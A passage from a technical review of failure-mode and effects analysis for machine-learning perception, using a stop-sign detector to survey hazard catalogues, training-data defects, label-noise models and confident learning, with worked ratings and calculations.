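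The 2020 definition of a concern covered both direct causes of a functional insufficiency and black-box traits that make safety hard to assess. The revised definition makes the list harder to use because it treats every concern as a source of a functional insufficiency. Leakage between training and test images mostly inflates the test score. In an FMEA worksheet, both leakage and incomprehensibility raise the detection rating of other rows, so the 2020 definition describes them better.

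The revised list covers networks that learn from labelled data and do not feed their outputs back into their inputs. Abrecht and colleagues also exclude tasks that give a single answer for a whole image. Strictly, the list therefore covers Hawkins's box-drawing stage but not the stage that names the sign. Wrong labels and brittleness affect the naming stage just as much, so an analyst can reasonably use the list for both.

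Abrecht and colleagues illustrate the causal chain with a road sign that requires drivers to stop but looks unlike any sign in the training data. If the network takes it for some other sign that also requires a stop, the car halts anyway and no hazard arises. Suppose the specification counts the hand-held signs at roadworks as stop signs. The detector's next row, with illustrative ratings, could then be:

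| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Stop sign missed |
| Cause: insufficiency | No training images of hand-held stop signs |
| Cause: trigger | A road worker holds up a stop sign |
| Local effect | No stop sign in the object database |
| End effect | Vehicle enters the roadworks without halting |
| Controls | Extra images of hand-held signs; a monitor for unfamiliar inputs |
| Ratings | Severity 9, occurrence 3, detection 8; risk priority number 216 |

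Partners in a publicly funded German project, Safe AI for Automated Driving, used the original concerns to structure their safety argument and develop mitigations. Abrecht and colleagues add that the idea inspired ISO/PAS 8800, which was still in preparation when they wrote. Both reports concern how people organise safety work, and neither shows that a team finds more causes with the list than without it.

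### Hazards along the life cycle

In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) at Siemens list 24 "AI hazards", meant for AI in any industry. They took the idea from a method in which safety engineers start with a ready-made list of hazards, such as the one for machinery in EU law. They collected the hazards from publications on safety, ethics, security and several fields of application, and cite one to four sources for each. The Bosch list of 2020 is a source for eight of them. In safety engineering, a hazard is normally a potential source of harm, but Schnitzer and colleagues use the word for the root causes that stop an AI system from working as intended, which are failure causes in an FMEA worksheet.

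Each hazard has a short description and a position on three axes:

- **Life-cycle stage** indicates when to act. The stages are scoping, data collection and preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, and monitoring and maintenance. A hazard can belong to several.
- **Mode** indicates how to act. Engineers can measure a technical hazard. A socio-technical hazard, such as harm to privacy, also requires a judgement about social values. A procedural hazard comes from what people do during development, so the remedy is usually documentation and review.
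- **Level** indicates who should act. The AI developer is mainly responsible for hazards in the software itself. Hazards at the application level, which includes the hardware and surroundings, also need experts in the field of use.

| Hazard | Stage | Mode | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIH 7: Choice of untrustworthy data source | Data | Procedural | System |
| AIH 11: Incorrect data labels | Data | Technical | System |
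| AIH 18: Lack of explainability | Modelling | Socio-technical | System |
| AIH 22: Operational data issues | Evaluation and deployment | Technical | Application |

Eleven of the hazards are technical, ten procedural and three socio-technical. Nineteen are at system level and five at application level. The data stage has the most hazards, with eleven. The many procedural entries are a strength of the list, but most of them are a step further back in the causal chain than the causes in the detector's worksheet. An untrustworthy data source, for example, matters because it may supply wrong labels. An analyst can record the procedural hazard as the underlying cause of the technical one, or start a separate worksheet for the development process.

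Schnitzer and colleagues call the list preliminary. It mainly covers deep neural networks because they compiled it around the needs of one industrial project, a network that detects a type of power-line ground fault that can start wildfires. The trial was four hours of interviews, over three sessions, with the project's lead data scientist and domain expert. They worked through four hazards and dropped one, discriminatory bias, because the data contained only voltages and currents. The trial shows that a small team can quickly sort the entries into relevant and irrelevant. Schnitzer and colleagues' conclusion that it showed the framework's effectiveness is too strong, because they simulated the process in conversation and report no measurement of the network before and after.

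*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same list, now under Bosch's term, but covers individual entries in much more detail. It applies three of them to a network in a driverless regional train that marks which pixels of a camera image show the track. It breaks each entry down into goals and then into requirements that the evidence either meets or fails. The three entries produce ten requirements, five of them for "Inaccurate data labels".

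One of those five tests how much wrong labels matter. Engineers train one copy of the network on accurate labels and another on labels that they have deliberately damaged, and compare the two on accurately labelled test images:

|P(accurate) − P(damaged)| ≤ ε

P is the performance score and ε is a limit that the team sets in advance. The result applies to the network in the train only if developers trained that network in the same way. The same entry also requires written labelling guidelines and a knowledge test for annotators, because one annotator might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track bed. These measures are procedural, although the 2023 list gives the mode of wrong labels as technical. An analyst should therefore treat the mode as a first suggestion for the type of control.

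The paper does not set values for ε or the other limits, since they depend on the application. It still shows that a catalogue entry needs a lot of work before it becomes a usable row. "Lack of robustness" was too broad to test until the team named conditions such as sensor noise, droplets on the lens and partly hidden track.

### Failures listed by development step

Torc's template, written with the German testing firm TÜV Rheinland, looks most like an FMEA worksheet. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the ML FMEA*, divide development into eleven steps, from requests for data to feedback from the deployed model. The text describes 37 potential failures. Most steps have three, deployment has six, and the validation of the finished model has four. Nearly every failure comes with at least one mitigation of its own:

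| Step | Potential failure | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocess data | "Poor handling of missing values can introduce biases" | Standard procedures for cleaning data |
| Analyze model | "Over-reliance on a single metric can provide an incomplete picture" | A range of metrics |
| Deploy model | "Lack of rollback mechanisms can make it difficult to address issues" | A way to return to an earlier release |

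Most of the failure descriptions combine a cause and its effect in one sentence, and the template separates them. For preprocessing, the failure mode is "Insufficient data preprocessing", and poor handling of missing values becomes one of its causes, under the guideword "Missing". The template supplies the step, failure mode, causes and controls, and the team adds the effects and ratings. In the stop-sign detector's worksheet, all of these failures appear either as causes or as weaknesses in the controls.

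The list has a large gap for any detector that learns from labelled images, because none of the eleven steps is labelling and none of the 37 failures is a wrong label. Labels appear only in a healthcare example of data cleaning. Some of the 37 failures are repeats. Outdated data appear under three steps, and overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely, appears under two.

Some of the mitigations do not match their failures. For an incorrect choice of algorithm, Schmitt and colleagues recommend optimising the settings, which improves the chosen algorithm but does not replace it. For delays in data ingestion, they recommend checks for accuracy and completeness, but images can pass both and still be out of date. An analyst should treat the controls as suggestions and check how each one would prevent or reveal the failure next to it.

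The unnumbered examples are often more useful than the numbered failures. They include cameras and laser scanners whose clocks are out of sync, lost data packets, sensors knocked out of alignment, and dust or moisture on a lens. All of these could go unchanged into the stop-sign detector's cause column.

Schmitt and colleagues suggest using the template as a checklist during development and as a quick reference after a failure in the field. In 2025 they had not yet demonstrated it on a project. In *The ML FMEA in Action*, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) follow up with lessons from applications and perspectives from the car, aerospace, industrial robotics and defence industries. They describe the method as a "practical toolset" that has matured through open-source work and validation across industries.

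### Catalogues for AI agents

Recent catalogues cover AI agents more, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a catalogue of agent failures in April 2025. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper* describes the FMEA that produced the catalogue, which covered current agent designs and those the team expected in future. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team also drew on its own attacks, asked other groups in the company to vet the entries, and interviewed outside practitioners. The catalogue groups failures by whether they concern security or safety, and by whether they are new to agents or already known from other AI systems. Hallucination, in which a model makes things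 up, is one of the known failures.

The team called this a first iteration, and Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories about a year later. Agents had begun to operate ordinary graphical interfaces, and developers had settled on a common way to connect models to outside tools, which brought new weaknesses. A year of tests on deployed agents also confirmed some original predictions, refuted others and revealed failures nobody had foreseen. A worksheet that draws on this catalogue should therefore record the version.

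Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, place agents and simpler models in the same table. Their AI-FMEA, compiled from reliability engineering and recent AI research, has twelve failure modes. Each has typical causes, signals that reveal it, controls, and one or more of four levels: the technical component, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the network of agents and people around it. Only three of the modes apply to learned models in general:

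| Applies to | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Learned models in general | Distribution/concept drift; brittleness to perturbation; miscalibration/overconfidence |
| Models that generate text or reasoning | Hallucination/unsupported generation; unsound reasoning |
| Single agents | Unsafe actions; tool/environment failure; memory poisoning/zombie memory; agent traps; evaluation-containment failure |
| Groups of agents | Multi-agent information loss; emergent pathology |

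For drift, the causes are "New users, sensors, policies, corpora". One signal is an error on a sentinel case, a fixed input with a known answer that engineers run repeatedly. For unsafe actions, the causes include excess permissions and a mistaken target, and the controls include an independent check before the agent acts. Even the row on brittleness is partly about language models, since its causes include fragile prompts, and the stop-sign detector takes no prompts.

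The table has no columns for effects or ratings. Pan and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper that failure rates are hard to supply because reports of AI incidents seldom state how much the system was in use, in miles, hours or tool calls. Analysts can use these reports to identify causes, but not to work out how often failures occur. The paper's case studies apply statistical models to cases such as 479 occasions when test cars left autonomous mode, but do not test whether the table's twelve rows help an analyst.

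Pan and colleagues name "incorrect prediction" among the failures of a technical component but give it no row in their table, although it is the most important failure mode for the stop-sign detector. Drift and brittleness are causes of a missed sign. Overconfidence is a failure mode only if the driving software uses the detector's confidence scores, for instance to decide whether to rely on the camera or another sensor.

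## Defects in training data

Defects can enter a training set at every step, from the first list of road conditions to the final split into training and test images. Most of them change the detector's weights, so they belong in the cause column of its worksheet. Overlap between training and test images mainly affects the detection ratings.

### Conditions nobody specified

When a team collects images to a specification, any condition the specification omits enters the data only by chance. Hawkins sets three levels of obscuration for the signs (none, 10% and 50%), but the levels do not specify what covers the sign. A team could therefore fill both upper levels with branches alone. A branch usually leaves some of the red visible, whereas wet snow can hide both colour and lettering. A model trained on this data would have no examples of snow-covered signs to learn from, and its most likely error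 would be to miss such a sign.

Comparing a dataset with its specification cannot reveal a condition missing from both. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 ties completeness to the "defined input space", so a dataset with no snow can be complete in that sense if the definition omits snow.

A longer specification brings a different difficulty. Hawkins requires images for every viable combination of six features. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage have three, which gives

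4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations

One image of every combination for each of the 43 sign classes would come to 74,304 images, more than the 52,000 in the whole dataset. Some combinations cannot occur, but the team still has to decide which of the rest matter.

### Conditions specified but not collected

Suppose a condition appears in a share p of all stop-sign images in the field. If a team collects n images independently of one another, the probability that none of them shows the condition is

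(1 − p)^n

If a condition affects one image in 2,000, the chance that a random sample of 5,000 images contains no example of it is 0.9995^5000, or about 8%. Reducing that chance to below 1% takes about 9,200 images.

Real images are not independent. A car that records ten frames a second takes dozens of pictures of the same sign, and if a hedge covers half of it, the hedge is in nearly all of them. What counts is then the number of different signs:

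| How the team gets 5,000 images | Independent chances | Probability that the condition is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 signs, 1 frame each | 5,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 signs, 5 frames each | 1,000 | 61% |
| 100 signs, 50 frames each | 100 | 95% |

The expected number of images with the condition is 2.5 in every row. But in the last row, the team will probably get none, and otherwise it will usually get 50 pictures of one sign behind one hedge. Routes and seasons make the images even more dependent on each other. If the cars only drive in summer, the chance of snow is zero and collecting more images does not help.

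Checking only that a condition appears in the dataset is also a weak test. Two or three images out of 5,000 contribute about 0.05% of the terms in the training loss, so they hardly change the weights. *CaDO* (Yu and Luo, 2026), whose data are written questions about cause and effect, defines coverage gaps more usefully. A gap exists where a type's share of the dataset is far below its share of the target distribution. By that definition, a condition with three images can still be a gap, but to identify it the team needs an estimate of how common the condition is on the road.

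### Biased sampling

A dataset can include every driving condition but in the wrong proportions. Training minimises the average loss over the dataset, so conditions that are common in the data outweigh rare ones, regardless of how often each occurs on the road.

Suppose 1% of the training images show night scenes, but 20% of the driving takes place at night. During training, a change in the weights lowers the loss by 0.01 on each daytime image and raises it by 0.5 on each night image. The average loss changes by

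−0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = −0.0049 on the training set

−0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.5 = +0.092 on the road

The training program keeps the change because it improves the training average. The detector becomes slightly better by day and much worse at night, when it misses more signs.

Developers also bias their samples on purpose. Hawkins asks for equal numbers of each sign, so the team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs. This stops the common signs from dominating the loss, but it also makes rare signs look more common than they are, so the model can report a rare sign too readily when the image is unclear. Hawkins therefore advises against balancing the verification data in the same way.

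### Faulty sensors and damaged records

Driving datasets often combine a camera with radar or a laser scanner. The interview study *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) lists poor synchronisation and incomplete calibration of these sensors among the errors that reach annotated data.

A small timing error in the training data can breach the detector's third requirement, which allows a position error of 1.2 metres. Suppose the team measures each sign's true distance with a laser scanner whose clock is off by a tenth of a second. At 50 km/h the car covers 1.39 metres in that time, so every recorded distance is off by that much in the same direction. Random errors would partly cancel out in training, but a constant error does not, so the detector learns to report signs in the wrong place. If the test images come from the same car, their distances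 have the same error and the test score looks fine. An independent survey of a few signs would reveal the error.

Corrupt records can remain even in cleaned datasets. In *Different Defects, Different Effects*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) audited MS1MV3, a refined collection of 5.2 million face images, and found cartoons, statues, images with several prominent faces, and crops with black padding over part of the face. In the stop-sign data, the equivalent would be a frame that turned half black during transfer but kept its label. Training then rewards the detector for reporting a sign in a black area, which can lead to false reports.

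Duplicates are valid images that carry too much weight in training. A car that waits at a junction for 30 seconds records 300 nearly identical frames of one sign, so that sign contributes 300 terms to the loss, while a sign recorded in a single frame contributes one. The detector gets very good at the repeated sign at the expense of others.

### Overlap between training and test sets

A random split can put copies of the same sample in both the training and test sets, just as it can with consecutive video frames. *BioDefect* (2026), a paper on datasets of faulty software, reports that up to 12.7% of the samples in one widely used collection are duplicates.

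For the stop-sign detector, suppose 20% of the test frames have near-copies in the training set. The detector finds the sign in 99% of those and in 94% of the others:

0.20 × 99% + 0.80 × 94% = 95.0%

It passes its 95% requirement even though its true rate is 94%. Overlap can also cause a team to choose a worse model. Hawkins's team trains many candidates and compares them on the internal test images, so overlap would favour the candidates that memorise best.

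Training and test data can still overlap after a team removes copies, because two different pictures can show the same place. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets whose recordings revisit the same streets in training, validation and test data. Methods for drawing road maps from sensor data scored significantly lower once the researchers split the data by location. A team should therefore keep all images of a street, and certainly all images of a single sign, in the same set.

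### Accidental correlations

Training favours any feature that lowers the loss, even one unrelated to the object the model is meant to detect. If 98% of the stop signs in the training images stand beside a white line across the lane, a model can find 98% of them by detecting only the line. Researchers call this shortcut learning. On the road, the model misses stop signs where the line has worn away and reports stop signs where the line belongs to a traffic light. A test set from the same streets has the same lines, so the model's test score stays high.

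A shortcut can persist only if the dataset lacks the images that would penalise it, in this case signs without lines and lines without signs. The defect is therefore a coverage gap in a combination of features. A team that counts signs and lines separately finds plenty of both and overlooks the gap.

Synthetic data added to fill a gap in a training set can introduce a new defect. Hawkins uses a generative model to make up for the shortage of heavy-rain images. Yu and Luo warn that traces left by a generator let models answer from surface patterns. If the team added synthetic rain mostly to stop signs, the traces would predict "stop sign". Hawkins's random checks of single images for relevance and accuracy would miss this, because the fault lies in how the images are distributed across classes. Adding the same rain to an equal proportion of images in every class would prevent it.

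### Experiments on the harm from each defect

In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) added six kinds of defect to clean tables, one kind at a time and in increasing amounts: inconsistent spellings, missing values, wrong feature values, wrong target values, duplicates and unbalanced classes. They then ran fifteen algorithms with the defects in the training data, the test data or both. The journal version is Mohammed, Budach and colleagues (2025), *The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data*.

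The results are consistent with an earlier data-cleaning benchmark, in which repairing missing values and wrong labels was more likely to improve predictions than removing duplicates or inconsistencies. Budach and colleagues also found that the effect of the same poor data varied by model. The ranking is a reasonable starting point for occurrence ratings on tabular data, but it transfers poorly to deep image networks because the study used simple models.

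Dias and colleagues worked with images and took the opposite route. They removed one kind of defect at a time from the face dataset and retrained the same network under the same protocol:

| Training set | Average validation accuracy | Training steps to match the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.20% | – |
| Duplicates removed (15.44% of images) | 97.27% | 23.7% fewer |
| Same number of images removed at random | 97.18% | – |

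The random removal is a good control because it shows that the gain did not come from the smaller dataset. Merging the records of people who appeared under two identities saved 21.8% of the steps and left accuracy about the same. Removing cartoons and statues saved a similar share, but the saving disappeared when the team also removed badly cropped and multi-face images. The differences in accuracy are tiny, so duplicates in this dataset mainly wasted computing time. That fits the low ranking of duplicates in the experiments on tabular data.

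Two problems complicate turning such results into ratings. Yu and Luo found that the accuracy of one fine-tuning run varied with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, more than the difference between good methods of cleaning data, so a team that trains once with a defect and once without it may be measuring noise. Defects can also interact. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, tests whether the effects of separate repairs add up, and reports an interaction between label errors and the distribution of the documents. An FMEA worksheet lists each cause in its own row, so it has no natural place to record an interaction.

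None of these figures measures the harm from a missing road condition, which is probably the most dangerous defect for the detector. Budach and colleagues did not remove whole conditions, and Dias and colleagues could only repair defects that were present in the images. Yu and Luo do inject coverage gaps and shortcut cues into their data, but their main result is about the repair. Models trained on their repaired data beat those from the best of five rival methods in 16 of 18 settings, by up to 9.1 points.

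### Safety analysis of a dataset

Clause 11.4.3 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers dataset safety analysis in about six pages, and the analysis calls for nearly the same information as the columns of an FMEA worksheet. According to Hawkins, a conforming team must identify potential insufficiencies in its datasets, their root causes and their potential to violate a safety requirement. The team then writes dataset requirements that prevent or mitigate these insufficiencies, and traces each one to the safety requirement it protects.

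Abbaspour and colleagues add that the analysis covers the dataset's requirements, design and implementation phases. They recommend HAZOP guidewords for requirements and design, and FMEA for design and implementation. They also check the dataset against nine properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability.

ISO/IEC 5259-2 (2024) takes a broader view. It belongs to a series on data quality for analytics and machine learning, became a European standard in May 2025, and has 23 quality characteristics with measures for them. A measure lets a team set a numerical limit, which a bare property does not. Many of the characteristics, such as portability and recoverability, have no bearing on whether a detector misses a sign. The table matches the two lists to the defects by the names of their entries:

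| Defect | ISO/PAS 8800 property | ISO/IEC 5259-2 characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Condition never specified | None | Relevance, at most |
| Condition not collected | Completeness | Diversity, representativeness |
| Biased sampling | Representativeness | Balance, representativeness |
| Sensor or timing fault | Correctness | Accuracy |
| Corrupt record | Integrity | Accuracy |
| Duplicate record | None | Similarity |
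| Training and test overlap | Independence | Similarity, at most |
| Accidental correlation | None | None |

The meaning of "completeness" varies between sources. Budach and colleagues measure it as the share of table cells that are not missing, so a table with 12 cells and two gaps scores 5/6. By that measure, a set of 5,000 fully labelled images of signs scores 1 even though none of the signs is obstructed.

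A badly worded requirement can also hide gaps in coverage. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a requirement for pedestrian images in which no more than 70% of the person is hidden. Their tests reject an image at 70.1% and accept one at 69.9%, but a dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would also pass. A coverage requirement needs to set a minimum number of images for each range of obscuration. Teams can't assume that a public dataset has adequate coverage either. Abbaspour and colleagues examined the publications behind three widely used driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, and found only partial evidence of completeness and representativeness in each.

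*Proposing the Use of Hazard Analysis for Machine Learning Data Sets* (Carter, Chan et al., 2023, Journal of System Safety) proposes a data FMEA that begins before the team chooses its data sources. The team starts from the hazards of the whole aircraft or vehicle and works out how a fault in each feature, source or signal would affect the model. It uses the results to decide what data to collect first. The paper suggests drawing on CV-HAZOP, a list of 1,469 computer vision hazards that experts built with guidewords. After collection, the team checks the dataset against the list. It fills gaps with synthetic data or protects against them elsewhere in the system, and reports any that remain to the certification authority.

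The timing is the best part of the proposal, because a missing condition costs far less to add before the cars go out. But the worked example is thin. Carter and colleagues list CV-HAZOP entries and leave each entry's effect on the model and its probability to further steps. The British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) has made a smaller addition that suits the same kind of analysis. Its data safety guidance now includes the guideword "insufficient" and a "Goldilocks" property for data whose quantity must be neither too large nor too small.

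Research taxonomies usually start from the data or the people who handle them rather than from a particular hazard. "Data smells", named after the "code smells" of software engineering, are suspicious patterns in recorded values, such as one placeholder repeated in thousands of rows. A program can easily search for them, but the search cannot reveal that nobody photographed a snow-covered sign, because it only examines recorded values. "Data cascades" are chains of problems that begin with neglected data work and grow at each later step. They suit a process FMEA, where an analyst can give each link its own row. *Handling imperfection* (Hagn, Heinrich and colleagues) offers a taxonomy for machine learning on data that still contain defects, which is more relevant to the controls column than to the causes column.

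### The row for partly covered signs

Hawkins found the shortage of heavy rain by counting images at each level. The published table of counts has columns for rain, fog and glare but not for obscuration, so it would not reveal a shortage of half-covered signs. The ratings below assume that the stop-sign dataset has no half-covered signs. The detection rating also assumes a separate verification set that includes them, as Hawkins's does. If the team tested only on images split from the same dataset, a detection rating of 8 would be more realistic, and the risk priority number would rise to 360. All the ratings are illustrative.

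| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Trained stop-sign detector |
| Failure mode | Stop sign missed |
| Cause: insufficiency | No training images of stop signs with about half the face covered |
| Cause: trigger | A branch, snow or a parked lorry hides half of the sign |
| Local effect | No stop sign in the object database |
| End effect | Vehicle does not halt in time |
| Controls | Minimum number of different signs for each level and type of cover; separate verification images; map of known stop signs |
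| Ratings | Severity 9, occurrence 5, detection 5; risk priority number 225 |

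## Labelling errors

A dataset can contain every road condition in the right proportions and still have wrong labels. How much a wrong label harms the detector depends largely on the labels of similar images. An isolated mistake does little harm if most similar images are labelled correctly, but if annotators make the same mistake on nearly all images of one kind, the detector learns it.

### Kinds of wrong label

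Researchers usually sort wrong labels by what the error depends on. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) names four common types: random errors, errors that depend on the true class, errors that depend on the image, and "open-set" errors, where the true class is not on the list of labels. An FMEA worksheet also needs entries for ambiguous images and faulty instructions, because they call for different controls. Leaving aside labels that an attacker alters, the kinds are:

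| Kind of error | Example in the stop-sign data | Useful control |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Annotator clicks the wrong menu entry | Second annotator |
| Confusion of two classes | New annotator thinks "no entry" signs count as stop signs | Test of annotators on similar signs |
| Error that depends on the image | Annotators skip signs half covered by a branch | Extra review of difficult images |
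| True class not on the list | Unlisted sign gets the name of the nearest listed one | An "other" class |
| No single right answer | A red blob ten pixels wide could be "stop" or "no entry" | Several annotators, with their disagreement on record |
| Faulty instructions | One page asks for every visible sign, another for readable signs only | Trial labelling before the main work |

A second annotator who follows the same faulty instructions will usually repeat the error, so agreement between annotators is weak evidence that a label is right. In the interviews for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, one annotation expert objected to 140-page guidelines. Another interviewee described guidelines that never defined which pedestrians were "relevant", so annotators decided for themselves. The study sorts 18 types of error under completeness, accuracy and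 consistency, and a car maker's safety expert called the list a "failure-mode catalogue". Several entries, such as "missing feedback loop", are weaknesses in the labelling process and fit a process FMEA better than the detector's worksheet. The researchers also dropped every error that came up three times or fewer, so the list can omit rare but serious ones.

Any single label for an ambiguous image overstates what people can see. *nuReasoning* (2026), a driving dataset, removes cases that remain ambiguous after two experts have reviewed them. This avoids a forced label but can leave a coverage gap, since distant and half-hidden signs are often ambiguous. A soft label keeps the image and records the split among annotators. If 8 of 11 annotators choose "stop", the label is 0.73 for "stop", with the rest spread over the other answers.

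### The noise transition matrix

A noise transition matrix describes how often annotators record each label for each true class. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) defines its entries as

T_ij = P(recorded label is j, given that the true label is i)

An invented matrix for three signs could look like this:

| True label | Recorded "stop" | Recorded "no entry" | Recorded "give way" |
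|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| No entry | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Give way | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

A label-noise matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each recorded label. Each row adds up to one, and the diagonal holds the proportions labelled correctly. Annotators record about 50 of 1,000 stop signs as "no entry", so that cell holds about 0.05. Purely random errors would spread evenly over the wrong labels in a row, but if annotators confuse two classes, most of the errors fall in one cell.

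The matrix cannot show errors that depend on the image, because all stop signs share a row. Suppose annotators mislabel 1% of clearly visible stop signs and 70% of half-covered ones, and 5% of the signs are half covered:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 70% = 4.45%

The matrix shows an error rate under 5% but doesn't show that most labels for half-covered signs are wrong. A team can avoid this by giving those signs their own row.

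### Why systematic errors do more harm

A model that fits its labels well tends to predict whichever label is most common for a given kind of image. With 43 sign classes and a share ξ of random errors, each wrong class receives ξ/42 of the labels. The correct label stays the most common as long as

1 − ξ > ξ/42, or ξ < 97.7%

If all the errors go to one other class, the limit drops to 50%, and the correct label's lead shrinks well before that. At 40% noise, the correct label has a 60% share whether the errors are random or systematic, but the next most common label has under 1% with random errors and 40% with systematic ones. In a small dataset, chance can easily erase the smaller lead.

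Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how well image classifiers tolerate labelling errors in their training data. With 100 randomly labelled examples for every correct one, a network still classified more than 90% of handwritten digits correctly. It also tolerated errors biased towards particular classes, provided that the correct label stayed slightly more common than any other. Noisier data required more correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten noisy labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty.

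These experiments do not apply to the half-covered signs, because the noise depended only on the class. If 70% of those signs have the wrong label, the model learns the wrong label for them, however low the overall error rate. Collecting more images under the same instructions does not help. For labels with two values, *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) shows that the bias is the difference between the probabilities of a false "yes" and a false "no", and that it does not shrink as the dataset grows. Even a minority of wrong labels can cause a detector to miss signs. If annotators overlook 40% of half-covered signs, a well-fitted detector gives such signs a confidence of about 0.6, and driving software that ignores anything below 0.7 discards them.

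### Missing, misplaced and spurious boxes

An annotator who overlooks a sign also creates a wrong label, because detector training normally treats any area without a box as background (Yang, Liang and Carin, 2020, *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*). The usual loss for a region with no box is −ln(1 − p), where p is the detector's confidence that the region contains an object. If the detector correctly detects an unlabelled stop sign with p = 0.95, the loss is 3.0, compared with −ln(0.95), or 0.05, if the sign is labelled. Training therefore penalises confident, correct detections of unlabelled signs most heavily, and moves the weights towards missing similar signs.

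Misplaced boxes lead to wrong positions. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) reports boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place in three driving datasets. Annotators had apparently fitted boxes to laser points without allowing for when the scanner recorded each point. A laser scanner takes about a tenth of a second to sweep the scene, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres in that time. The errors grew with the object's speed, so this cause matters for moving traffic but hardly for a fixed stop sign. An error in the box around a half-hidden stop sign is more likely to come from the annotator guessing where the hidden half ends.

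Spurious boxes mark objects that are not visible in the camera image. *AutoVDC* (2025) gives examples from KITTI in which the object is almost completely hidden, although it may be present in the 3D data. A detector trained on many such boxes can learn to report signs from the surroundings alone, which leads to false positives.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Developers test a model by comparing its answers with the test labels, so errors in those labels corrupt the evidence as well. Take a model that chooses between two classes and is right 98% of the time, and test labels of which 3% are wrong independently of the model. The model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong:

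0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.03 = 95.1%

Wrong test labels make a model look worse than it is when they fall on images the model classifies correctly. If the model makes the same mistakes as the labels, its score is too high. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and the model misclassifies 2% of the images, each time giving the same answer as the wrong label. It scores 99%, because it agrees with the 97% of labels that are right and with another 2% that are wrong. A perfect model would score only 97%, so a team that compares the two scores would choose the worse model.

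*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives a general formula for c classes whose wrong labels are spread evenly:

measured error = R × (1 − cη/(c − 1)) + η + c/(c − 1) × Cov(g, η_x)

R is the true error rate, η the average share of wrong labels, g the probability that the model is right on an image, and η_x the probability that the image's label is wrong. The covariance is zero when model and label errors are independent, and negative when the model and the labels tend to be wrong on the same images. In the two examples, the first two terms give 4.88%, and the shared errors reduce this by 3.88 points, to a measured error of 1%.

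Shared errors are likely when the same annotators label the training and test images. Suppose they leave 10% of stop signs without a box, mostly half-hidden ones. The detector finds 96% of the labelled signs and 20% of the others:

0.90 × 96% + 0.10 × 20% = 88.4%

The detector scores 96% on the test, above the 95% requirement, but actually finds 88.4% of the signs. If developers make it better at finding hidden signs, the test counts each extra sign it finds as a false report.

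### Confident learning

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so teams use models to pick out suspicious ones. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out a widely used method:

1. Split the data into parts, usually four. Train a model on all but one part and have it predict class probabilities for the part it has not seen. Repeat until every image has a prediction.
2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives that class over all images with its label. This average is the class's threshold.
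3. For each image, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of them as the likely true label.
4. Count the images for each pair of recorded and likely true labels. Scale the counts to match the number of images with each recorded label. The result also gives an estimate of the noise transition matrix.
5. Treat images whose two labels differ as suspected errors, rank them, and remove them or send them to reviewers.

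Suppose the thresholds are 0.90 for "stop" and 0.70 for "no entry". If an image labelled "stop" scores 0.20 for "stop" and 0.75 for "no entry", the method flags it as a probable "no entry". If it scores 0.50 and 0.45, it reaches neither threshold and the method leaves it out of the count. Separate thresholds matter because models are often more confident about some classes than others.

The method assumes that errors depend only on the true class, and it works only if the model is right where the label is wrong. It is therefore weakest at finding mistakes that annotators make consistently. It can also only check existing labels, so it can be used on the names in Hawkins's third stage but cannot find a sign that has no box.

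In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten common test sets of images, text and audio. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example that was checked, and the recorded label counted as an error if fewer than three of them supported it. About half of the labels reviewed were errors. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for a set of sketches.

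For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the initial figure for label errors was 6%. Experts then found problems with 16% of a sample of unflagged labels, which put the total nearer 20%. More than half of these extra problems were images that fitted two labels, so many of the problems were ambiguities rather than mistakes.

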